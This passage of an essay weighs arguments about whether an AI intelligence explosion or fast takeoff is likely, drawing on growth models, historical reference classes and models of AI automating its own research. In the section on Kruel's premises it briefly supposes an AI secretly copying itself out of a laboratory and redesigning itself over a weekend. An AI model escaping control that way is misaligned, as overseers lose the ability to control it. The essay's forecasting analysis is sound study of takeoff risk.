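Bostrom's mathematical case starts from history. He supposes that a system doubles in capacity every 18 months under constant human effort, roughly in line with past improvements in computer hardware and software. If the same effort keeps producing the same percentage gain, each additional unit of intelligence must be getting easier to add, so recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Now let the system contribute to its own design. If human effort is 1 and the system adds effort equal to its intelligence *I*, then

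d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*)*I*

where *k* is the growth rate that doubles capacity in 18 months under human effort alone. Starting from *I* = 1, this equation gives the doubling in 7.5 months and the infinity at 18 months.

Thorstad disputes both of Bostrom's historical assumptions, that research effort was constant and that intelligence kept pace with hardware. The research needed to sustain hardware progress rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He argues that with these corrections, Bostrom's model does not produce even exponential growth.

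These are good objections, but refuting an argument for a claim only returns readers to the credence they had before hearing it, so someone who started at 30% goes back to 30%. Thorstad's conclusion that the hypothesis is improbable therefore depends on the low prior and on his four reasons for expecting growth to slow. Chalmers and Bostrom were also writing in 2010 and 2014, before AI did much AI research, so refuting their arguments does little to discredit evidence that has appeared since.

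### What it takes to move from 1% to 50%

A credence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Reaching even odds takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99. From a prior of 10%, the required ratio is 9, and from a prior of 0.1% it is 999.

The laboratory announcement in the earlier example had a ratio of 3. Four independent facts of that strength would raise the credence from 1% to 45%, and a fifth would raise it to 71%. Someone who started at 10% would reach 50% after two.

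Individually weak facts can also add up to strong evidence. Ten independent facts with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 58, which raises a credence of 1% to 37%. Someone who dismissed each fact as too weak would still be at 1%. Waiting for strong evidence is therefore good advice only if many weak, independent facts can together count as strong evidence.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what evidence would convince Thorstad, short of people stumbling into an intelligence explosion. The question matters because someone with a very low credence could find each new fact insufficient until the takeoff is over. One answer is to set likelihood ratios in advance. For example, a sceptic might assign a ratio of 30 to AI doing nearly all of a laboratory's research for a year, with each improvement arriving sooner than the last. Observing this would raise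 their credence from 1% to about 23%.

### Replies to Thorstad

That question appeared in May 2024 beneath Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper, where Thorstad answered some of his critics. Jaime Sevilla, of the research group Epoch AI, thought Thorstad had confused a fast takeoff with a slower one in which growth still accelerates. Sevilla also argued that leading models of economic growth assume ideas get harder to find, yet still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work and people can convert economic output into more AI workers.

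Thorstad replied that he had presented diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt, not as a decisive obstacle, and that he was asking for an argument strong enough to outweigh those reasons. He added that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one, and that people who disagreed with economists' scepticism about explosive growth should publish in economics journals. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, rejected this distinction because economists generally regard new technology as the main cause of long-term growth.

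A commenter on Kruus's earlier *Summary* asked why the growth must be sustained when a few days of it might be enough. Thorstad answered that growth that wasn't sustained would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. He granted that one or more sudden leaps could also produce a break, but thought them harder to defend. The commenter replied that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own fate.

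How long growth must last depends on how far beyond human level AI has to go. A tenfold increase takes a little over three doublings, and a thousandfold increase takes ten. Thorstad's population example is a serious problem for any argument that needs ten doublings, but world population did more than double between 1900 and 1975. Another commenter on Kruus's précis argued that intelligence may be the wrong thing to measure. If AI could supply vastly more intellectual labour than people do, the practical effect would be large even if no machine became a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

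Philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Forethought researcher Tom Davidson develop a similar reply in *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety but has better arguments for it and faces weaker objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more to the critics. It describes the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but treats it as credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

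Recent mathematical work gives Thorstad some support on the extreme version. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the time for each trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. But Ord also describes a class of faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinity. A person can therefore consistently assign a 1% chance to Bostrom's hyperbolic curve and a much higher chance to a takeoff of less than a year.

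### Which claim is the default?

The idea of a burden of proof comes from the courts. A jury that thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should acquit, because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Similarly, the lack of proof that a fast takeoff is coming might be a good reason for a government not to act on the idea. But it does not establish whether the probability is 1% or 30%, so a person who chooses 1% has to give reasons for that number.

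One common reason for a very low credence is that growth normally continues as before, but what counts as continuing depends on how far back a person looks. World output has grown at roughly 3% a year in recent decades, while over a much longer period the growth rate itself has risen. Thorstad told the forum that economies had moved from slower to faster modes of growth, but that growth within each mode had not accelerated. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this sounded very much like growth accelerating over time. If the long-run pattern is acceleration, a forecast that it will continue is not extraordinary.

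In *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Davidson tested the appeal to steady growth. He asked whether economics gave strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, which would rule out an AI-driven economic explosion this century. He found no good reason to dismiss an explosion on those grounds. This removes one argument for a prior close to zero, though it does not make an explosion probable.

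"As before" is ambiguous for AI research too. Suppose AI has been improving at a steady pace, and AI systems then multiply research effort by ten. One person expects the steady pace to continue. Another expects the past relationship between effort and progress to continue, and so predicts a faster pace. Both forecasts project the past, and neither is neutral.

A better reason than continuity for Thorstad's low prior is that the hypothesis he targets is very specific. It would be false if growth stopped, slowed down or stayed steady at any point before a thousandfold increase. The same reasoning applies less strongly to a takeoff of a year or less, because more kinds of growth would produce one.

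### Kruel's five premises

Kruel (2012), in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, tries to show that a fast takeoff is improbable by listing what it requires. He was arguing against donating to the Singularity Institute, the organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his view, an explosion happens only if all of these premises are true:

- Fast, and therefore dangerous, self-improvement is logically possible.
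- It is physically possible.
- It is economically feasible.
- It is the default outcome of creating AI with general intelligence.
- People develop such an AI quickly.

Kruel uses antimatter to illustrate the gap between physical possibility and economic feasibility. Half a gram would match the Hiroshima bomb, but producing that much would take two billion years.

He gives no probabilities, but the arithmetic is simple. If each premise has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is

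0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

If five premises each have a probability of 40%, the product is about 1%. A person could therefore find every premise nearly as likely as not and still have a very low credence in the conclusion.

Premises are independent if learning that one is true would not change the probability of the others. When they are not independent, each number in the product must be the probability of that premise given that the earlier ones are true. Commenters pointed out that anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible. The third premise therefore implies the first two, and without counting those separately the product rises to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. Kruel admitted that he had been "simply wrong" to count them separately.

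One commenter added that the last two premises are unnecessary. Self-improvement could happen without being the default outcome, and an explosion could follow even if people took a thousand years to develop the AI that started it. Without those premises, only economic feasibility remains, which is not enough because many feasible things never happen. Kruel's list needed a premise that someone does set off the process and that it runs quickly. If that had a 50% chance given feasibility, the resulting probability would be 35%.

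Premises can also be linked through a common cause. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to speed up. If it is easy, each of five premises has a 95% chance of being true, and if it is hard, each has a 45% chance. Each premise still has an overall chance of 70%, but the chance that all five are true is about 40%, more than double what it would be if the premises were independent.

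Dividing a claim into more steps can also lower the estimate. The blogger Gwern Branwen imagined someone who thinks it overconfident to give any premise more than 99%. Two premises at that limit give 98%, but splitting each into three steps at the same limit gives 94%, although nothing about the world has changed. The effect is much larger at lower probabilities. Someone who splits a 70% premise into three steps and gives each step 70% reduces it to 34%. To keep the original estimate, the steps would have to average about 89%. This mistake is known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

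Multiplying premises also gives too low an answer if there are several routes to the same outcome. If better algorithms, better chips and better training data each had an independent 17% chance of causing a fast takeoff, the chance that at least one would do so would be 43%. The real figure would be lower, because all three routes could fail for the same reason, such as experiments that nobody can speed up. A reply to Kruel's earlier post *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* made the more general point that the title poses a false choice, because anyone can describe the same event either as a list of things that must all happen or as a list of alternatives.

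A supporter of a fast takeoff could apply Kruel's method to a gradual one. They might list five conditions for it, such as easy discoveries running out early, chips staying scarce and experiments remaining slow. Giving each a 70% probability and multiplying them would put a gradual takeoff at 17%. But the probabilities of a fast and a gradual takeoff must add up to 100%, so they can't both be low. The gradualist would object that any one of those conditions might be enough to slow things down. Commenters made the same objection to Kruel's list.

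Kruel's method works better against detailed stories. Suppose someone predicts that a single AI will secretly copy itself out of a laboratory, redesign itself over a weekend and far exceed human ability by Monday. Each detail they add can only lower the probability of the whole story, even if it makes the story more convincing.

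## What past transitions and inventions suggest

Thorstad and Kruel judge the case for a fast takeoff by how much it assumes. A forecaster who takes the outside view instead looks at how quickly past upheavals and inventions unfolded. The best-known projection of this kind, by Robin Hanson, leads to a world economy that doubles every few weeks, although people often expect history to point to slow change.

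### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He found that a few long periods, which he calls modes, describe the record well. Output doubles at regular intervals within each mode, and each new mode has a much shorter doubling time than the one before. He listed animal brain growth before these modes for comparison. The largest brain size has doubled about every 34 million years since animals became common in the fossil record.

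| What grows | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Human hunters | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farming | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 57 times |

If the next mode brings a speed-up like one of these three, its doubling time will be 15 years divided by 148, 267 or 57, which is about five weeks, three weeks or three months.

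The table leaves out an extra mode that Hanson's curve needs between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he finds hard to interpret. Including it splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller speed-ups, of about 15 and 4 times. If the next speed-up were the size of the first, output would double in one year, or in four years if it were the size of the second. The projected doubling time therefore depends partly on whether the Industrial Revolution was one transition, which gives weeks, or two, which gives years.

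*Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, rounds the last two speed-ups to factors of 250 and 60 and projects a doubling time of "a week to a month". Dividing a 15-year doubling time (about 5,480 days) by those factors gives longer estimates of about 22 and 91 days.

The article does not include the calculation, but the 1998 paper suggests an explanation. Hanson's preferred version of the model lets an old mode and a new one blend, so it has no extra mode. If their outputs are x and y, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is a simple sum when a is 1. The switch is abrupt when a is large and very gradual when a is close to 0. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which helped farming. On this reading, the world economy of 2000 was still in the middle of a slow transition. Its 15-year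 doubling time was a blend, and industry alone would double output every 6.3 years.

Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and 60 gives 9 and 38 days, or roughly a week to a month. The published range probably comes from this division, though it mixes two versions of the model. If industry doubles output every 6.3 years, it grows 144 times as fast as farming, not 60. The paper's own calculation uses the preferred version throughout and gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, also from 1998, which gave a range of one month to four years.

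### Testing the projection

Much of this depends on very little data. The series has 54 points, and the economist Brad De Long derived the early output figures from population estimates. Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. The hunters' doubling time is close to the one those two estimates imply, and the speed-ups of 148 and 267 both depend on it.

World output has also grown more slowly since 2000 than the model implied. A 15-year doubling time means growth of 4.7% a year, and the preferred version implied nearly 6% by about 2020, when industry was due to overtake the older mode. Actual growth is just under 3%, which doubles output in about 25 years. Speeding that up by a factor of 250 or 60 would cut the doubling time to five weeks or five months. The slowdown may not last. David Roodman noted in an essay for Open Philanthropy that earlier slowdowns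 ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment.

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the preferred one predicted 22-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold. But industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the test shows how well the model projects an existing growth mode and doesn't show how well it predicts a new one.

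A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in 1700 who knows only the speed-ups of 148 and 267. Dividing farming's doubling time of 860 years by each gives a next doubling time of 3 to 6 years. The actual figure was 15 years, so this forecaster would have overestimated the speed by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Someone who expected farming's growth rate to continue would have been wrong by a factor of 57. The method did better than assuming no change, though this is a single trial.

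In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky points out that growth may have accelerated continuously rather than in separate modes. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted such a curve, which reached infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. Hanson's best curve of this type reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, compared with 1.8% for the separate modes.

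### Growth of the whole economy

An economy could take decades to enter a mode in which it doubles monthly, so a short doubling time doesn't imply a fast takeoff. According to Hanson's article, the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry took a few centuries. If "a few" means three, the switch to farming took about 1% of the hunters' doubling time, and the switch to industry took about a third of the farmers'. The same fractions of 15 years are about two months and five years. Of the two, only a transition like the one to farming would be fast by the one-year standard.

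In the slower case Hanson describes, world output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold within two more years. This case would be close to the boundary of Christiano's test, since output might or might not double over four years before it first doubled in a single year.

All these figures measure output, not how capable the machines are. Hanson expected the next mode to come from computer emulations of human brains, which factories could make far faster than people can raise and educate children. He stresses that his forecast does not require the machines to become more intelligent than people, or to improve at any particular rate. He later estimated on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that an economy based on these emulations could double about every month.

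AI capabilities could also explode without an economic explosion. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones notes that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. Desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive, because the tasks that computers can't do limit how much people produce. Jones still considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. Someone who compared AI only with the inventions of those 150 years would expect no economic explosion, but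 might well expect one after looking back 10,000 years.

Hanson's projection also doesn't support the idea that one project will suddenly outgrow everyone else. In the 2008 debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it suddenly comes to dominate most industries. He wrote that sets of tools do sometimes improve one another quickly, but that these "storms" usually run out, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

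The closest real case Hanson could think of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better and better tools for thinking. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He accepted that the origin of life was winner-take-all. Farming and industry spread their gains more widely, which he thought was mainly because information leaked more easily between competitors.

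Yudkowsky replied that farming "sets too low a standard". He thinks the key factor is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to compete, and that this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Counting past transitions cannot settle this argument about causes.

### Prophecies of a new world

*Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a 2010 LessWrong post by the user taw, makes a much less favourable comparison. It groups the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, whether good or evil. Because taw considers this class huge and puts its success rate at 0%, the post assigns the idea a very low probability.

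The post doesn't list cases, so we have to guess the number. A simple counting rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which stops a short run of results from producing complete certainty. With 100 failed prophecies and no successes, the rule gives 1 in 102, or about 1%. With 1,000 it gives about 0.1%. In the comments, taw made a similar argument that forecasters should allow a high chance of something more extreme than any past case when they have very few cases, but not when they have a great many. taw added that past cases are rarely independent, which makes exact figures hard to calculate.

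Commenters objected that the method would rule out every new technology, since each one, until it works, belongs to a class of attempts that have never succeeded. Yudkowsky summarized the rule as "On average, nothing ever happens for the first time" and cited the Wright brothers. taw answered that highly unusual things do happen but are extremely hard to predict reliably, even if they seem inevitable afterwards. Another commenter proposed a different class, the shocking things that people said science would never do, which includes flying machines, the transmutation of elements and travel to other planets.

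taw's class is a record of believers, not of events. New worlds did arrive with farming and industry, but hardly anyone had prophesied them. The record is therefore a good reason to discount the confidence of people who announce a new world. It is a poor guide to takeoff speed, because that question assumes that AI has already reached human level. In most failed prophecies, the thing that was supposed to bring the new world, such as a messiah, never appeared at all. Those cases are little help in working out what would follow if it did.

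### How often technologies leap ahead

Christiano and other gradualists expect AI to improve as most technologies have, without sudden jumps. AI Impacts tested how common such jumps are, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 technological trends, including the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the time needed to send a message across the Atlantic. A jump counted as a large discontinuity if it added more progress than another century of the previous trend would have. It also counted as robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of that trend.

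Ten events met both conditions. One was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times. Five more events produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the trend was too unclear for this to be remarkable. The printing press and penicillin caused no robust jump on any measure the researchers tried. Neither of the two AI trends had a substantial jump. In 2008 computer chess was four years ahead of its trend, and the image-recognition system AlexNet was a few years ahead of a very short trend.

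The study supports several different credences. A trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump in any one year, or 3% over thirty years. Such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends, which is a better match for takeoff because a takeoff is a stretch of progress rather than of time. At least one such jump occurred in 32% of the trends. Grace treats that figure as an upper bound because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps and even offered a bounty for suggestions. The same bias probably inflates the 14%.

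A takeoff can also be fast without a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on LessWrong, distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is fast but continuous. If AI were already improving faster every year, it could go from human level to far beyond within a year without leaving its trend. The size of a jump depends on the trend a researcher assumes. Measured against steady growth in ship size, the steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and against that trend the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

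Changes of pace are more informative than jumps about a takeoff that is fast but continuous. In what she calls a quick observation, Grace noticed that the pace of progress changed quite sharply at least once in 15 of the trends. In 14 of them, such a change coincided with a jump. Sharp accelerations are therefore fairly common in the history of technology, though few were anywhere near as large as a fast takeoff would require.

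### Successor species and the origin of life

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander compares AI with two classes of past events. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed off humanity, which suggests that the risk of AI doing so is about 0%. But a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* replaced *Homo habilis*, and the predecessor has always died out, which suggests a risk of about 100%. Alexander used the second class to show how easily someone can reverse the answer by choosing a different comparison, and did not offer 100% as his own estimate.

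He was writing about extinction, but the same species are evidence against a fast takeoff, because these replacements took many thousands of years. The dozen steps also belong to one family tree, so they don't count as a dozen independent trials.

Yudkowsky proposed a class with only two members in his reply to taw, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. They are the origin of life and the point at which humans began to design things, which only evolution had done before. Both changed the process by which complicated things come into being, and he would expect AI that improves itself to be a third such change. He concluded that people who predict that things will go on roughly as before end up looking "pathetically overconservative". With two successes in two cases, the counting rule gives a probability of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%, for another change of that kind. The rule can't be used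 to estimate how long the change would take, and both earlier ones took far longer than a year.

The table shows roughly what someone would believe about a fast takeoff if they relied on only one class. The figure for growth modes is based on the two human transitions. When both are scaled to today's economy, one is shorter than a year and the other is longer.

| Reference class | Cases | What happened | Resulting credence |
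|---|---|---|---|
| Growth modes | 3 speed-ups | Growth became 57 to 267 times faster | About 50%, if AI starts a new mode |
| Major inventions of the past 150 years | No agreed count | US growth stayed near 2% a year | Close to 0%, measured by output |
| Prophecies of a new world | "Huge" | None came true | 1% or less |
| Technological trends | 38 | 10 events caused large, clear jumps | 3% to 14% for an abrupt leap |
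| More intelligent successor species | About 12 | Every predecessor died out, slowly | Close to 0% for speed, though 100% for replacement |
| Origins of life and of human design | 2 | Both broke with the earlier pace | 75% for a similar break, none for its length |

### Reference class tennis

These credences range from almost nothing to 75%, so the choice of reference class largely determines the answer. Yudkowsky calls arguments in which each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own "reference class tennis". When taw proposed the class of failed prophecies, Yudkowsky replied with "beliefs the future will be just like the past", which also has a success rate of zero.

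He complains that people search for a reference class that supports a conclusion they have already reached, then present the result as neutral history, which hides their actual reasons for the conclusion. He adds that any outcome will seem to have had an obvious precedent. If one AI suddenly outgrows everything else, people will say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it was like farming, and if nothing happens, they will say it was like the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel.

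Hanson objected in the comments to being portrayed as wanting to end the discussion with one projection, since he had spent a great deal of time on Yudkowsky's other arguments. He proposed that both sides examine the concepts they use to group cases and ask how well each concept has served earlier forecasters. This is reasonable, but it replaces a dispute about classes with one about concepts. *Taboo “Outside View”* goes further and proposes dropping the term altogether, because people had used it for so many different kinds of reasoning.

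People can choose different precedents in good faith. An economist who studies modern growth will naturally think of electricity and computers, and someone who studies evolution will think of brains. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups in its title stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that the reason may be their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI.

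### Choosing a class without bias

Once there is some other reason to think a class is relevant, its size helps show how far to trust its frequency, because a frequency based on a thousand cases is more stable than one based on two. A rule of always preferring the largest class would favour taw, but anyone can enlarge a class by defining it more loosely, and the extra cases may have nothing in common with AI except a description.

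Another is to prefer cases with similar causes. The reason, according to a commenter on taw's post, is that people group things by features they can see and hope that the hidden features that determine how those things develop will be similar too. Yudkowsky's version is that the new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from one another, like another ball from the same barrel. The experiments in which people predict better from their own past record than from their plans meet this condition, since a student's next essay is much like the last. But a class of wildly different things would also meet it, so the old cases must also resemble one another.

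The study of technological trends contains almost nothing like an intelligence explosion, because ships and bridges do not design their successors. Growth modes are a closer comparison. Hanson argues that a larger economy allows its members to explore more innovations, which can speed growth up further, although innovators also use up the easy ideas. Engelbart's project was closer still, since its whole purpose was to improve the tools for making tools, but it petered out. However, people did all the thinking in that project, and an AI that did the research itself would remove that limit. Deciding how much this difference matters requires a theory of how research works, so anyone who chooses a reference class by its causes has already taken an inside view.

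A forecaster can also fix the reference class before seeing the results, which prevents them from changing it when the answer is unwelcome but doesn't correct a bad choice. AI Impacts did this in part by applying one definition of a jump to every trend, though its choice of trends was less neutral. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, which is some evidence that she was not steering towards a favoured answer. Hanson published his projection long before today's AI systems existed, but he chose the number of modes after looking at the data, partly by judging which curve looked right. In a comment on taw's post, he suggested a better test, which was to collect earlier long-range forecasts about science and technology and find out how many came true.

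None of the reference classes passes all three tests. There are many prophecies, but they have no shared cause, and the evolutionary classes have too few independent cases and no bearing on calendar time. The study of technological trends is a good reason to give a credence of perhaps 3% to 14% to a near-instant leap that breaks with all earlier progress. It is much weaker evidence about a takeoff that speeds up smoothly and is over within a year.

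The two or three transitions between Hanson's growth modes are too few to establish a doubling time in weeks. But they do show that growth has sped up by a factor of 50 or more and stayed at the faster rate, so history does not support putting the probability of a fast takeoff close to zero. Someone who relies on both reference classes could defend any probability from about 5% to 50%. The right figure in that range depends on whether AI will be one more product of human research or will take over the research itself.

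## Reasoning from how AI research works

Someone who takes the inside view tries to work out what drives progress, and from that whether AI will take over research or remain one more product of it. Yudkowsky argued this way in the 2008 debate with Hanson, but he claimed little precision for it. An engineer can calculate the path of a rocket that has never flown, because physicists understand each part of the problem exactly. Nobody understands intelligence that well. Yudkowsky thought that if the arguments were heavily on one side, causal reasoning could still show that progress ought to speed up at some point, but not by how much. He called this the weak inside view.

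His main example was Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years. Human engineers produced that trend with brains that ran at the same speed throughout. If minds that think a million times faster took over the engineering, he would expect chips to improve faster. He did not predict the new curve's shape or when it would reach a physical limit. A commenter replied that computers already help design chips, and that each generation needs more of this help just to keep the doubling time the same. This is a fair warning that better tools don't necessarily speed up progress. But people still had to do whatever the tools could not, so the trend is poor evidence about what would happen if machines did all the work.

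### The Lucas critique

The main argument against extrapolation in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) comes from economics. In the United States, lower unemployment used to go with higher inflation, a relationship economists call the Phillips curve. It held while the Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the Fed gave up that goal to push unemployment lower, employers and workers began to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. In what is called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern arising from people's behaviour can break when the conditions behind that behaviour change, so a forecaster has to model the behaviour itself.

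Technological trends are patterns of this kind, since researchers with much the same brains produced all of them. Yudkowsky once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law kept its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that the superintelligent machines would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. He offered an equally naive calculation, in which chips double in speed every 18 months of a researcher's thinking time and the researchers themselves run on the chips. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that takes 4.5, so the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He did not believe this figure either, but he expected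 faster researchers to beat the old trend.

A sceptic can say that chips might become too hard to improve. Yudkowsky replies that if difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have kept up exponential progress either. This reply leaves out the growing number of engineers. Thorstad pointed out that the research effort behind chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. But the same figures support Yudkowsky's argument. An eighteenfold rise is about four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistor count. If effort had grown as fast as transistor counts, progress would have accelerated sharply. However, AI software may not improve as much with research as chips did, and faster chip designers would still have to wait for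 factories.

By itself, the Lucas critique only shows that a trend may break. To conclude that it will break upwards, one must also assume that more or faster thinking produces faster progress. Hanson was wary of such assumptions because new theories are easy to invent, and he wanted people to test them on familiar subjects before applying them to remote ones. Yudkowsky conceded that his own model made only "vague qualitative predictions". More recent models of AI research are meant to improve on this by using measurable quantities.

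### A model of the feedback loop

Most of these models adapt one that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general. Let *A* be the level of AI software, for example how much AI work a given computer can do, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^*a* ÷ *A*^*b*

The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *a* determines how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 1, doubling effort doubles the pace. If *a* is 0.5, doubling effort raises the pace by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the pace unless effort rises to make up for it.

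While people do the research, *R* rises only as fast as laboratories can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(*a* − *b*)

with a new value for *k*. Growth accelerates only if *a* is greater than *b*. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = *a*/*b*, which they call the returns to research effort. The loop sustains itself if *r* is above 1.

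If *b* = 1 and *a* = 1.2, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. Infinitely many doublings would then take about 7.7 times as long as the first. If *a* is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The software never stops improving, but the tenth doubling takes six and a half times as long as the first.

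These curves differ greatly in the long run but much less in the first year. Chan and colleagues use estimates that software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long and *a* is 1.2, efficiency in the model becomes infinite in just under three years. After one year, however, the software is about eight times more efficient, compared with six times at a steady pace, and the pace of improvement does not reach ten times its starting level until month 31. A self-sustaining loop can therefore be too slow to produce a takeoff within a year.

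Progress can also be fast at first even if the loop must eventually fizzle. Suppose that *a* is 0.7, which guarantees a fizzle, but that research effort jumps tenfold on the day AI takes over the research. The pace of progress immediately rises by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five. It then declines, but takes about 17 months to return to its old level, and in the first year the software becomes about 84 times better. So *r* > 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast takeoff. The speed also depends on the size of the initial jump and on how much better the software has to be before AI is far beyond human level.

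AI could conceivably add far more research labour than leading companies have now, which is thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, in a day. An AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a person's working day of research tasks. OpenAI's computers could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems.

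But the number of copies is not the same as *R*. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reviews experiments with groups of AI agents and finds that adding agents gets many tasks done sooner but does much less to increase the difficulty of the problems they can solve. He thinks the gains diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. Yudkowsky would partly agree, since he ranks better-designed minds first, then faster or larger ones, then extra ones. If both are right, a model that only counts copies overstates the effect of having many of them and leaves out the effect of making them cleverer.

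### Limits to the accelerating case

Few if any researchers expect growth to actually become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord compares the accelerating curve to the early part of any growth process that later levels off. An exponential describes the start of such a process well, and so might a curve that rises towards infinity, as long as the limit is far away. In the model, *r* falls below 1 as the software approaches the limits set by physics and computer science.

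How much this matters depends on how far away the limits are. At *a* = 1.2, if software can improve only a thousandfold, the first ten doublings use up almost all the room for improvement, and the pace only quadruples. But in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Tom Davidson and two co-authors estimate that the software loop could raise effective computing power by about 13 orders of magnitude, or 43 doublings. In the same example, the last of these would have to take about ten hours, and something else would probably slow the process long before then.

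Some parts of AI software may have little room for improvement even if the software as a whole has more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, so its efficiency can at most double. They also describe how AI can improve an easy component faster than a hard one. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. The result would be a "growth spurt" that ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

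### Estimates of the returns

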